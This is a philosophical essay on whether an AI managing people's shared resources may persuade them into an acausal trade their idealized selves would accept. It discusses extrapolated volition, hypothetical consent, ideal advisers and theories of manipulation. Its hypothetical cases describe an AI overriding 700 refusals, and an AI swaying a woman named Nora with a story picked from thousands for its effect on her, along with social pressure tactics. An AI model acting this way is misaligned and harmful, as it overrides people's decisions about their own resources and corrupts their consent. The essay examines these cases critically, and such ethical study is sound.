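# Persuading People to Accept What Their Idealized Selves Would Endorse: Consent or Manipulation?

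## The proposal to persuade people instead of overriding them

An artificial intelligence (AI) that acts for people will sometimes predict that they would change their minds. For example, it may expect that a group would accept a deal they now reject if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. The AI could make the deal over their objections, wait for them to change their minds on their own, or try to persuade them. If it tries to persuade them, nothing happens until they agree, which looks respectful. But a skilled persuader can get people to agree to a great many things, and agreement won this way may lack the authority that consent normally has. Philosophers who write about manipulation and consent have studied the same problem with human persuaders, such as doctors, advertisers and friends.

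The problem is unusually hard for acausal trades, because the people who agree to them never find out whether they were right.

### Acausal trade

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate or affect one another, each acting on a prediction of how the other reasons. Suppose two civilizations live so far apart that no signal from either will ever reach the other. People in one value forests anywhere in the universe, even in places they will never see, and people in the other feel the same way about music. Each could easily make some of what the other loves, but neither can send an offer. The forest-lovers reason that there are probably people elsewhere with different tastes who are asking themselves the same question and thinking about it in much the same way. If the forest-lovers decide to make music for strangers, that is evidence that strangers like them are deciding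 to plant forests, so they make the music.

Suppose the forest-lovers would lose 5 units of value by making the music and gain 15 if the distant people planted forests. Let *p* be the probability that the distant people plant forests if the forest-lovers make music, and *q* the probability that they plant forests if the forest-lovers keep their resources. Making the music then has an expected value of 15*p* − 5, and keeping the resources has an expected value of 15*q*, so the trade is worth making when *p* − *q* is greater than one third. The difference might be close to 1 between near-copies, but it could be small between strangers who merely resemble each other. Under causal decision theory, a leading account of rational choice, the correlation between the two groups' choices has no weight. Making music here does not cause anyone to plant a forest there, so the forest-lovers simply lose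 5 units. Clever and well-informed people hold that view, so a refusal to trade acausally need not come from ignorance.

In ordinary trade, a merchant who ships wool to a cheat finds out when no wine comes back, and trades with someone else next year. In an acausal trade, no later event shows whether the distant partner kept its side, or whether there was a partner. If the forest-lovers estimate *p* − *q* at one half and the true figure is one tenth, they will keep making music at a loss, and will observe exactly what they would have observed had they been right. Only further argument can correct a mistaken decision to accept or refuse the trade, so someone who was argued into it depends heavily on the argument having been a good one.

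Social pressure helps no more than experience does. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the long-term future, notes that much past moral progress happened because wronged groups protested, struck and organised on their own behalf. The essay warns that many future questions will have no such group to object, and that still stranger issues, such as acausal trade, may take far more deliberate effort to get right.

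### Extrapolated volition

Moral philosophers have long discussed the idea of consulting a wiser version of a person. Its best-known form in writing about AI comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a paper about what goal people should give to an extremely powerful AI. The paper starts with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but his helper knows that it is in box B. Handing over box A would give Fred what he asked for, but it does not seem like help.

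Yudkowsky describes the problem in several ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A, and will predictably wish he had picked box B. He wanted the diamond, and asked for box A only because he guessed it was there. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B all along, even while he is asking for box A.

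All of these descriptions apply in the box example, but only some apply to an acausal trade. Fred's disappointment, and the regret that follows from it, depend on his opening the box, and nobody ever observes the result of an acausal trade. The remaining claims are that the person really wanted something else and that a better-informed version of the person would choose differently. Fred can check both within seconds by opening the box, but a person whom an AI has advised to trade with a distant civilization has no such check.

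The paper then extends the idea beyond missing facts. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together" with other people. The diamond example illustrates knowing more. Thinking faster would help someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would find and prefer a much simpler way after another week's thought. To illustrate the wish to be a better person, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to murder a man named Steve. Fred tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but in fact he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would look back on the plan with horror if he had less hatred in him. The paper includes growing up together because people form their views in company, so a forecast of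 what someone would think after years alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to them. The word "coherent" in the title refers to a further step, in which the AI acts on the wishes that many people's extrapolated volitions share.

The extrapolated self, or idealized self, is the person who would result from these changes. The actual person has today's beliefs and values. The gap is the difference between what the two would accept. What the extrapolated self is like depends on the idealization procedure, the rule for which changes to make to the actual person and how. Yudkowsky does not supply one. He writes that the AI takes what it knows about Fred, does "something complicated", and produces an answer. He adds that the label guarantees nothing, because one could give the same label to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves.

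One kind of change on the list is already close to persuasion. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the theory, gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but could be talked out of it in a long conversation about the effects of revenge on civilizations. The extrapolated self's wants are therefore, in part, what the actual person would want after a conversation that hasn't happened. Persuading the person means having that conversation, so persuasion looks like a natural companion to the theory. But different conversations may lead to different conclusions, which raises the question of which one to have. A small version of this problem appears in Arbital's example of a person whose pizza preferences run in a circle. If what this person would ask for varies wildly with exactly how someone explains the circle to them,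 Arbital recommends falling back on simpler kinds of help, such as letting them pick their own toppings.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" to describe how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated self's wish to the person as they are now, and also how firm the steps leading to that wish were. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained, as in the standard case of Fred and box B. At a medium distance, the person would agree after extended education and argument, and the conclusion would seem massively obvious in retrospect. Yudkowsky puts Fred's change of heart about Steve here. At a long distance, the person finds the wish blankly incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from outrageous or annoying. His example is a far-future self who will probably value cheesecake enormously for no reason that anyone alive today could grasp.

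These grades of distance affect what a persuader can do. At a short distance, simply telling the person is enough. At a long distance, the person cannot follow an honest explanation, so a persuader who gets a yes must have got it some other way. The hard cases lie in between, where the person can come to agree, but only after a long course of teaching that the persuader designs. Acausal trade is probably one of these cases for most people. The story about forests and music takes a minute to tell, but judging whether *p* − *q* exceeds one third requires patience, some decision theory, and a view about what distant civilizations are like.

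### Override, wait or persuade

Yudkowsky's helper could advise Fred to ask for box B, or open both boxes and let him look. The helper could also simply hand him box B, or destroy box A with a flamethrower. Other options are to let Fred make his mistake, so that he takes more care next time, or to quietly move the diamond into box A. Except for moving the diamond, these options fall under the three courses open to an AI that sees a gap.

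The AI can override people and act on what their extrapolated selves would accept. They then get the benefit now, but the case for acting depends entirely on the AI's prediction, and they have no say in whether it is right. Yudkowsky warns human helpers against going beyond what a friend would readily agree to, and he wanted to limit even an AI. He argued that far-off future selves should have a strong power to call out "Wait! Stop!", but that the AI should demand much more certainty before taking a specific positive action on their word. Later in the same paper he demotes this to an optional rule. An acausal trade is a specific positive action because it spends people's resources on purposes they have not adopted.

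Waiting avoids this. When people's development cannot be predicted, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open until they have decided. But waiting delays whatever the trade would have achieved, and loses it permanently if people never accept the trade. The AI would also still influence people while it waited, because managing their affairs affects what they learn and whom they talk to, whether or not it has the trade in mind.

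The remaining option is to persuade, and a short exchange of comments on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, contains both a proposal of this kind and a rival to it. One commenter claimed that people are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled. Another, gRR, replied in *All of gRR's Comments + Replies* that values depend on knowledge, and retold Fred's story from memory with the boxes in different colours. Someone values a blue box because they think it holds a diamond, but the diamond is really in the red one. gRR suggested that a good extrapolated wish would limit how quickly it is fulfilled. The AI would let the person take the blue box, then convince them that they want the red box, and only then present it. gRR made an exception for cases where this is impossible, such as when the blue box contains a horrible violent death, and said the AI should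 then withhold the blue box.

The person gets the blue box first and can open it, so by the time the AI argues for the red one, the person can see that the blue box is empty, which supports the AI's case. In an acausal trade, taking the blue box corresponds to turning the deal down, and people who turn it down find nothing missing afterwards, so the AI has only its arguments. gRR's proposal is easiest to accept when the person can also see evidence that the AI is right.

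The other commenter doubted that the exception would come up often, because a superhumanly powerful AI could build a third box, put a diamond in it, paint it blue and hand it over. gRR agreed that extrapolated values would recommend the same. Like moving the diamond, this works only if Fred and his extrapolated self ultimately want the same thing. It doesn't help if the actual person objects to the trade itself, since the resources either go to what a distant civilization values or they don't.

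The other commenter then objected more broadly that when an AI steers people towards or away from values they might come to hold, it "must be guided by the humans' actual present values". The AI may be wrong about the future values, and its own actions help determine which values people end up with. The commenter admitted that this position has many downsides but saw no better option. The position still allows persuasion. A person who refuses the red box may want to hear the case for it, and the AI would then be serving a present wish by making that case. But the AI could not justify steering someone only by predicting that they will approve later.

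gRR replied that the two views might agree in practice. People's extrapolated selves would probably themselves hold that an AI should not promote extrapolated values against conflicting actual ones, so an AI that followed them would hold back anyway. Perhaps so. But then the restraint depends on another prediction, and lapses if that prediction comes out the other way, whereas a rule tied to present values stays in force whatever the AI expects. Behind this lies a disagreement about which values count. For gRR, extrapolated values are the true ones and present values are approximations to them, sometimes very bad ones. A critic in the same set of comments answered that nobody actually holds the extrapolated values today. The critic also feared an AI that changes people without any consensus among them beforehand, and then points to the consensus of satisfied people that the change has produced.

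### A deal for 1,000 people

In a hypothetical case, an AI acts for 1,000 adults and manages their shared resources. It has found what it takes to be a good acausal trade. The deal gives 5% of the resources to what distant civilizations value, in the expectation that similar reasoners there will do the same for what these 1,000 people value. The AI explains the deal and asks for a decision, and 300 people accept it now. The AI predicts that the extrapolated selves of 800 people, including those 300, would accept it.

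The gap is therefore 500 people. Another 200 would refuse even after all the learning and reflection that the idealization procedure allows, and that is no reason to suspect they have made a mistake. Forethought argues that people who start from different moral views and reflect in different ways may reach very different conclusions without any error of fact or logic, even with superintelligent advisers. The essay compares reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever directions they take, but may be far apart after 100 miles. The figure of 800 is likewise a forecast of where 1,000 people's reflection will lead, and a different idealization procedure might have produced a different number.

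If the AI overrides the refusals, it commits the property of 700 people who have said no, including 200 it expects will never agree. If it waits, the 5% stays where it is, and some of the 500 may come to accept the deal in their own time or may never think of it again. If it tries persuasion, it can talk to each of the 500 for as long as they will listen, and it knows a great deal about them and which arguments are likely to convince them. Suppose it persuades all 500 to say yes without saying anything false. Has it obtained their consent or manufactured it?

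## Deciding whether the idealized self's approval justifies persuasion

Before the AI talks to any of the 500, it predicts that their extrapolated selves would accept the deal. If this predicted approval were enough to authorize the deal, the AI could commit the 5% today. It might still explain itself to everyone as a courtesy, but if 100 of the 500 listened to the end and refused, it would go ahead anyway. Asking for their consent would be slightly dishonest, because their answer would make no difference.

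Now suppose that the predicted approval is not enough. The deal's authority then has to come from 500 people actually saying yes, and each yes has to be valid. A doctor who lies to get a patient's signature on a consent form can't make the signature valid by showing that a well-informed patient would have signed. If that were enough, the doctor would not have needed the signature. Similarly, an AI that tricked people into agreeing couldn't excuse the trick by showing that their extrapolated selves would approve.

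On this reasoning, the prediction provides either the whole justification or none of it. There may be a middle position, in which the extrapolated self's approval permits the AI to try to persuade people but does not permit the deal. Whether that position is defensible depends on how much hypothetical approval can justify.

### Hypothetical consent

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known attack on hypothetical agreement in *The Original Position*, a 1973 article about John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls had argued for two principles of justice by claiming that rational people would agree to them if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker form of an actual one.

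In one of Dworkin's examples, poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One player wants to throw the hand in. Another refuses because he knows he is about to win. He would certainly have agreed to throw in such hands if someone had raised the question before the game. But Dworkin thinks this only draws attention to how fair and sensible the proposal is. If the refusing player can answer the argument that it is fair, his hypothetical agreement is not a further argument he has to answer.

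In another example, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. This example has less force against relying on an extrapolated self's approval, because that self knows more than the actual person, whereas the Monday owner knew less than the Wednesday one. The poker example still applies. If an AI tells someone that their wiser self would accept a deal, that person can ask why, and then has to assess the wiser self's reasons.

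Dworkin makes an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. It matters whether the man would agree to a transfusion, because he was already inclined to agree at the time and loses nothing by not being asked. The 500 people are awake and currently inclined against the deal.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends hypothetical consent within limits. He first states the objection to it more precisely. An unconscious patient would consent to a transfusion because she wants to live and continue her projects. If her hypothetical consent makes the transfusion permissible, and those reasons explain why she would consent, then the reasons themselves make it permissible, and her hypothetical consent seems to add nothing. Enoch accepts that the reasons make it permissible but denies that her hypothetical consent is therefore redundant. He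 compares that inference to arguing that chemistry explains nothing in biology because chemistry rests on physics. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and a biological fact may depend only on its being soluble. Similarly, a patient might consent from love of life, duty to her family or blind obedience to doctors, and the doctor may only need to know that she would consent.

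To find out when that is so, Enoch identifies two reasons why actual consent matters. One is nonalienation, or living in line with one's deep commitments. The other is sovereignty, or having the last say over what is one's own to decide.

He illustrates nonalienation with a Christian Scientist who refuses a transfusion on religious grounds and a man who refuses one because he is afraid of needles. If both fall unconscious, the main obstacle to treating the man is gone, because he never identified with his fear and may have wished to be rid of it. Treating the Christian Scientist, however, is still an assault on who she is. Hypothetical consent can track this difference if the hypothetical conditions filter out superficial desires and bring out deep ones.

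To illustrate sovereignty, Enoch describes his daughter keeping the salt from him at dinner out of concern for his health. None of his deep commitments depends on salt. But once he has insisted that it is his body and his life, the decision is his, and what he would have decided in other conditions is irrelevant.

The people who reject the acausal trade probably include both kinds of refuser. One woman may find the idea of trading with civilizations she'll never hear from creepy, but wish she didn't. A man may believe that a community should spend what it has on its own members, and have built his life around it. Overriding them would wrong the man more, but it would take a decision away from both. Enoch is especially confident that sovereignty matters in politics. He argues that a government that acts in line with everyone's deep commitments but gives them no say is still a dictatorship.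 An AI that controls the shared resources of 1,000 conscious adults is much more like a government than like a doctor with an unconscious patient, so the approval of their extrapolated selves does not authorize the deal.

The idealized self's approval may still count for something. Enoch points out that consent can make a wrong less serious without making it right, and that something can be a reason for an action without making the action permissible. Grill, in *Respect for what?*, goes further and proposes that respecting a person's will means respecting both their choices and their preferences, with some priority for preferences that are informed and coherent. On that view, an AI that sees a conflict between a person's choices and preferences owes respect to both, and successful persuasion could bring them back into agreement.

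### Ideal advisers

Another problem is that the AI has predicted what people's extrapolated selves would accept, which may differ from what those selves would want for the actual people. The philosopher Peter Railton built this difference into his account of what is good for a person. In a 1986 passage quoted in the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), he imagines turning an individual, A, into A+ by giving him full information about himself and his circumstances and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual situation.

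Asking what the idealized self would advise avoids assuming that what suits an improved person also suits the unimproved one. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self's desire for hard problems has little bearing on what would make a good life for the labourer.

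For the acausal trade, the AI should therefore ask each extrapolated self whether it would want the actual person to accept the deal, whether it would want the AI to try to persuade them, and whether it would want the AI to make the deal if they still refused. The answers can differ, and the AI can't infer them from a forecast that 800 extrapolated selves would accept the deal. Enoch credits the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil with the case of an absent colleague who would gladly lend a book to anyone who asked, but would resent someone who took it without asking. He also argues that an ideal adviser would very probably not want the actual person to have sex that they had refused.

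The philosophers Connie Rosati and David Sobel doubt that such an adviser could speak for the person. As Shemmer summarises them, both argue that the idea of a fully informed self is incoherent. To compare possible lives, the adviser would have to know how the same event feels to people with different outlooks, and so hold conflicting points of view at once. Rosati adds that even if such an adviser could exist, a person might regard it as "not really her". A review in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service gives the example of someone who freely tells her friends their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, but if she has none herself, she may be unmoved by what an empathetic adviser wants for her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would like it.

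Rosati is unsure how far this goes. She allows that an informed standpoint can have authority if it addresses the concerns that led the person to look for better information. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers her by counting personal ideals as part of what already motivates a person. Yudkowsky similarly includes the wish to be a better person. Both replies make the adviser less alien by connecting its advice to something the actual person cares about now, so they help only when that connection exists.

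Shemmer's examples show how to look for one. Someone is about to drink a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin. The adviser can justify telling them to stop, because they already want to stay alive. But suppose the person has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and the adviser has tried vanilla and prefers it. That preference comes from an experience the person has not had, and serves no goal they already have, so Shemmer argues that the adviser cannot justify urging vanilla on them. (Many people would say that it can, since they would probably enjoy the vanilla. Shemmer answers that this assumes an idea of pleasure or well-being which the theory was supposed to explain.)

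An extrapolated self could approve of an acausal trade for either of two reasons. It might think the trade will get the forest-lovers more forests, which they already want, or it might have come to love the music of distant strangers for its own sake. A forecast of 800 acceptances could include both kinds of approval, and the AI would have to persuade people very differently in each case. It can tell someone who loves forests that the trade will produce more of them. But if the approval rests on a new love of strangers' music, the AI would first have to give the person that love, and the approval of a self that already has it is weak support for doing so.

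Shemmer also proposes a minimum condition for respecting the actual self's autonomy. The adviser must in principle be able to justify its advice to the actual self, or to someone the actual self has good reason to trust. Otherwise, he argues, the advice becomes an imposition.

### Yudkowsky's warning and the people of 1800

Yudkowsky warns near the start of his paper that people could easily abuse his theory. Among humans, if Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," that settles it. People are bad at working out what their friends would want on reflection, and they have evolved a strong tendency to interfere in other people's lives for those people's own good. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He mentions that society makes an exception for parents and children.

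Yudkowsky did not extend the rule to a very powerful AI. His example is a genie that tries to explain to Fred why his wish is dangerous, but grants it once Fred orders it to stop arguing. Yudkowsky denies that giving Fred such a genie would help him. But the genie would protect Fred by not acting, whereas the AI in the acausal trade would have to act against the wishes of people who ask it to leave their resources alone in order to make the deal.

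His rule about positive acts and vetoes also applies differently to these cases. He reasons that preventing one narrow outcome takes less influence than steering humanity into one, so it needs less agreement among extrapolated selves. If people's far-future selves love cheesecake, that may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with it today, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. An AI that expects people to regret a deal they now favour therefore has strong grounds to warn them. It needs better evidence before it argues people into a deal they now reject, because it would be steering them towards one particular outcome, even though they could still refuse.

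Yudkowsky also gives the best argument against letting present refusals decide. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that federal law had imposed on every state the view that black people are people. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. If the people of 1800 had held a veto, they would have blocked much that people now value. Yudkowsky is certain that something about even a very good future would horrify people today. Arbital has a similar example, in which ancient Greeks preview the future that their extrapolated volitions would choose and are appalled that it lacks glorious deaths in combat.

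These examples show that horror at first sight is poor evidence that something is bad, but not that the AI may ignore a considered refusal. The time travellers have seen the result without the arguments and experience that led to it, so their refusal is not yet a considered one, which is a reason to give them the arguments. Much of what the people of 1800 would have vetoed was also other people's freedom. A slaveholder's sovereignty doesn't extend to whether another person is free, so ignoring his veto doesn't violate it. The 700 people who refuse the acausal trade, however, are declining to spend their own resources. Distant civilizations may get less as a result, but they have no claim on those resources comparable to an enslaved person's claim to freedom.

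Yudkowsky opposed persuasion. Asked what should happen if someone disagreed with the extrapolated volition of humankind, he wrote that the AI would hurt people by arguing with them, or even by displaying its reasoning. He thought people should invent their own philosophies, or they would one day consult their extrapolated volition and find that its only method was to consult itself. He wanted an AI that would "shut up and help". He also denied that its conclusions had any moral authority or that he would be obliged to move his opinions towards them.

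But he was thinking mainly of emergency aid to civilization, on which he expected people's extrapolated wishes to agree. An acausal trade hardly counts as emergency aid, and if the AI stays silent about it, it must either make the deal without people's knowledge or drop it. His worry about dependence still applies to an AI that persuades, because telling people "Your wiser self would say yes" encourages them to stop thinking. The AI should not offer that claim in place of the reasons behind it.

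### Permission to persuade

The middle position needs to claim only that the extrapolated self's approval gives the AI a reason to raise the matter again with someone who has refused. Evidence that the person has made a mistake would be reason enough. Enoch notes that people can use "What would Jesus do?" as a guide without believing that an act is right because Jesus would do it. A forecast that someone would change their mind can likewise suggest that they have missed something. The essay *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. Doggo is really a simple robot with no consciousness. Alfred would stop caring about Doggo's happiness if he knew this, which is a good reason to tell him.

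Enoch describes a case close to the middle position. A composer seems to have made a mistake in a score, but she is present and insists that she hasn't. Others may try to convince her, and may even want to change the score out of loyalty to her deeper musical commitments. But if they change it over her protests, they can't plausibly claim to respect her sovereignty.

A neighbour with an opinion doesn't need permission to argue with someone, so the approval of that person's extrapolated self would add nothing. This is less obvious for an AI that already controls people's resources, can come back every day, and has had a no from them. Such an AI needs a reason to take up more of their time. The forecast provides one for the 500, but not for the 200 who the AI expects would refuse even after full reflection. It has explained the deal to those 200, so it should leave them alone unless they ask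 to hear more.

A harder objection is that the AI may be skilled enough to foresee that it will persuade all 500 people. Permission to try is then, in practice, permission to make the deal, and the middle position becomes the view that approval authorizes everything. The middle position holds up only if each person could still refuse for their own reasons and the refusal would count. A correct forecast of what people would accept on reflection can't show that an attempt met this condition. An AI could correctly predict that a woman would accept the deal after ten years of reflection, and still have got her to agree today by wearing her down.

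A refusal must also be able to end the attempt. If the AI takes every no as a sign that the person needs another conversation, it isn't treating the decision as theirs. Yudkowsky's sentence about Fred gives a reasonable stopping point, although he wrote it for humans. The AI should stop and wait when someone understands the case for the trade and still disagrees, because either the forecast was wrong or the change of mind depended on more than hearing the argument, such as years of experience.

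### Persuasion at each distance

How much honest persuasion can achieve depends on how far the actual person is from the extrapolated self's wish. When the distance is short, persuasion consists of telling people a fact and, where possible, letting them check it. Alfred, for example, can open Doggo up and look at the wiring. The attempt also tests the AI's forecast that he will readily agree. If he hears the explanation, looks inside and still wants Doggo to be happy, the AI has misjudged either the distance or Alfred himself.

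At a medium distance, persuasion is more like a course of study. For the acausal trade, the course might cover why some philosophers treat one's own choice as evidence about the choices of similar reasoners, why causal decision theorists disagree, and how anyone could estimate *p* − *q*. A student can assess each step but probably can't check everything, and will take some of it on trust. Shemmer's condition helps here, because a student who gets lost in the decision theory could ask a friend who knows the subject to go through the argument, and the AI should be able to satisfy the friend. The AI also has to stay uncertain about its forecast for longer, since a student's being unconvinced halfway through isn't evidence for or against it.

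At a long distance, where the person cannot follow an explanation, the AI could still get a yes through repetition, flattery or fear, but that yes would not reflect any judgement about the deal. The alternative is for the person to consent on trust, as patients often do when they agree to an operation without following the surgery. But nobody can find out how earlier acausal trades turned out, as a patient can with a surgeon's earlier operations. An excellent record in medicine or accounting would be some evidence of the AI's honesty and general competence, but only weak evidence that it is right about civilizations no one will ever observe. A knowledgeable friend can't help either if the wish is incomprehensible to everyone alive. People could ask a second AI, but they would need grounds for trusting it too.

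Yudkowsky wrote that he could imagine turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but that he would want "a comprehensible reason" for doing it. An honest AI persuader could try to offer one by setting aside the merits of the deal and arguing, in terms people can follow and dispute, for relying on its judgement. It should tell those who agree that they are consenting to rely on the AI. If it can't make even that case in terms they understand, it can't honestly get their agreement, and should wait until they have learned enough to be closer to their idealized selves.

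## Telling rational persuasion from manipulation

An AI may have good reason to try to change someone's mind and still go about it badly. Nora is one of the 500 people who refuse the trade now but whose extrapolated selves would accept it. She loves forests, and she refused because she can't see the point of giving anything up for music on worlds she will never visit. The AI sincerely believes that the deal is right for her. It could take her through the argument about similar reasoners, which might take months. Instead it tells her about a gardener on a distant world who gets up before dawn to water saplings for people he will never meet, and who sometimes wonders whether anyone is doing as much for him. The AI tells her that it made the gardener up, but it chose this story after comparing thousands, and it knows that this one will work on her. Nora can't bear to let the gardener down, so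 she says yes without having thought about *p* − *q*.

Many people would say that the AI manipulated Nora, but it is hard to say why. It didn't lie to her or threaten her, but it also didn't use rational persuasion, which consists of offering reasons that she could assess for herself. Philosophers usually describe manipulation as influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Most find it objectionable, but they disagree about what it is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys the main accounts. Noggle warns against counting everything between rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation. Anyone who did that and also thought manipulation was always wrong would have to condemn every form of influence except rational persuasion.

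### Bypassing reason and hiding the influence

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, gives an example of manipulation in which students condition the psychologist B. F. Skinner. They supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and soon he was lecturing from the hallway. The example fits the view that manipulation bypasses reason, because Skinner never considered whether to move. Subliminal advertising would also fit this view if it worked as well as people imagine.

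Nora, however, listened to a story and made a decision, as most people do when someone manipulates them. In *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin describes a medical researcher recruiting terminally ill patients to test a drug. He tells them truthfully that the drug often has serious side effects but extends life for twice as long as the standard one. He leaves out that this means two months instead of one. Gorin thinks the researcher manipulates the patients, even though his method only works if they reason about what he tells them.

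A looser version of the account defines manipulation as any non-rational influence. This covers the gardener story, but also graphic pictures of what smoking does to people, asking someone to imagine being in another person's place, and dressing up for a job interview. Few people would call all of these manipulative. One could reply that emotional appeals are often rational, but then a judge still needs to know which ones are manipulative, which was the original question.

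Another proposal, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019), defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The definition works well for framing effects. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who picks the wording to get a yes relies on an effect that the patient doesn't notice. The surgeon can't defend this by saying that there has to be some wording. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, passengers on a packed subway train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival job candidate out of the door. Likewise, an AI has to begin its description of the trade with either the forests or the cost, but that doesn't entitle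 it to begin with whichever gets more acceptances.

But some manipulation is completely open. Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* describes a woman called Janice who has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father thinks she should save the money, and all weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice may know exactly what her father is doing and still give in. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, mention possible replies, such as that open pressure of this kind is really coercion, or that people can know about an influence in one sense and lose sight of it in another. But it seems a stretch to say that Janice's father coerced her.

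Nora knows that the AI is telling her a story to get her to agree. She doesn't know that it chose the story by predicting her reaction to thousands of stories. Dowding and Oprea (2024) propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. In a simple version for this case, we would ask whether Nora would still have said yes if the AI had told her how it chose the story. If she would have felt tricked and reconsidered, the AI was relying on her ignorance. If she would have said yes anyway, that proves less, since Janice would also have cancelled her holiday after a full explanation of her father's methods.

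### Pressure

Janice's father makes it unpleasant for her to do what she wants. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a similar case in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). A doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Refusing would be awkward, whereas under coercion it would be overwhelmingly hard. Faden, Beauchamp and King count cases like this as manipulation. Their account explains nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, but not Iago, the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*, who drops hints and plants a handkerchief until Othello believes his wife Desdemona is unfaithful. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore claim only that it is one way to manipulate people.

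A single story puts little pressure on Nora, but the AI could easily add more. It manages her resources and can talk to her every day, and she may have come to care what it thinks of her. If she agrees because she doesn't want to disappoint it, she is in much the same position as the doctor's patient. The AI could also pressure her by changing her situation instead of working on her mind. Barnhill gives the example of a couple discussing a camping trip that only one of them wants. That parent calls out to the children to ask who wants to go camping, the children cheer, and the other parent gives in. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) adds the example of a chairperson who arranges a series of votes so that the preferred option is likely to win. Similarly, an AI could ask Nora for her answer in front of neighbours who have already accepted. A judge should therefore find out what bad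 consequences Nora would have faced for refusing, apart from losing the benefits of the trade, and whether the AI had created them.

Someone who kept offering Nora rational arguments after she had made it clear that she didn't want them would also be influencing her too much, though Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts that such persistence is manipulation.

### Trickery and induced mistakes

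Iago's methods suggest that manipulation is a kind of trickery. *Manipulative Actions* develops this idea by picturing belief, desire and emotion as three psychological levers, each with its own ideals. People should attend to beliefs that are true and relevant, their desires should fit what they think they have most reason to do, and their emotions should draw their attention to what matters most. Noggle proposes that manipulators try to make someone fall short of these ideals, as the manipulators understand them. Iago, for example, knows that Desdemona is faithful and tries to make Othello believe otherwise.

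Noggle accepts some non-rational influence, such as describing the suffering of starving children in vivid detail. When influence works on feeling but moves people towards the ideals, he calls it "non-rational counseling" and doesn't count it as manipulation. The AI can make a good case that it was counselling Nora. It believes she is wrong to refuse, and that her lack of interest in forests she will never see doesn't fit her own love of forests. As far as it can tell, it has moved her closer to what she ought to want.

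Noggle's 2025 book *Manipulation* extends the idea to pressure. He now holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and that people who give in to pressure make the mistake of acting against their own better judgement. They may not always do so, since Janice might reasonably decide that a holiday isn't worth her parents' distress. Noggle's account also seems to clear the AI of manipulation, because if the trade is right for Nora, accepting it isn't a mistake.

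However, if the judge looks at what went on in Nora's mind before she decided, the AI may not be cleared so easily. The gardener doesn't exist, so she can't let him down, and his early mornings have no bearing on whether the trade is worth making. If the AI knows this, it has deliberately given her a feeling it considers out of place to get a decision it considers correct. By Noggle's 1996 standard, that is manipulation after all. But the AI would not be manipulating her by this standard if it thought pity for an imaginary gardener was a fitting way to feel about distant strangers.

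Barnhill changes Noggle's account in a way that makes it harder to clear a well-meaning person of manipulation. In one of her cases, a stubborn patient won't take his heart medicine until a nurse says flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?", and he smiles and takes it. Barnhill calls this manipulation even though it is good for him. On her definition, a manipulator makes people fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically bad for them, or are likely to be in the present context. More simply, the manipulator gets someone to succumb to a weakness. Giving in to flirtation helps this patient, but people who do what flirtatious strangers ask will often regret it. Committing resources out of pity for a character in a story also looks like a weakness, and swindlers know how to exploit it. A judge who followed Barnhill could decide that the AI manipulated Nora even if the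 trade was excellent for her.

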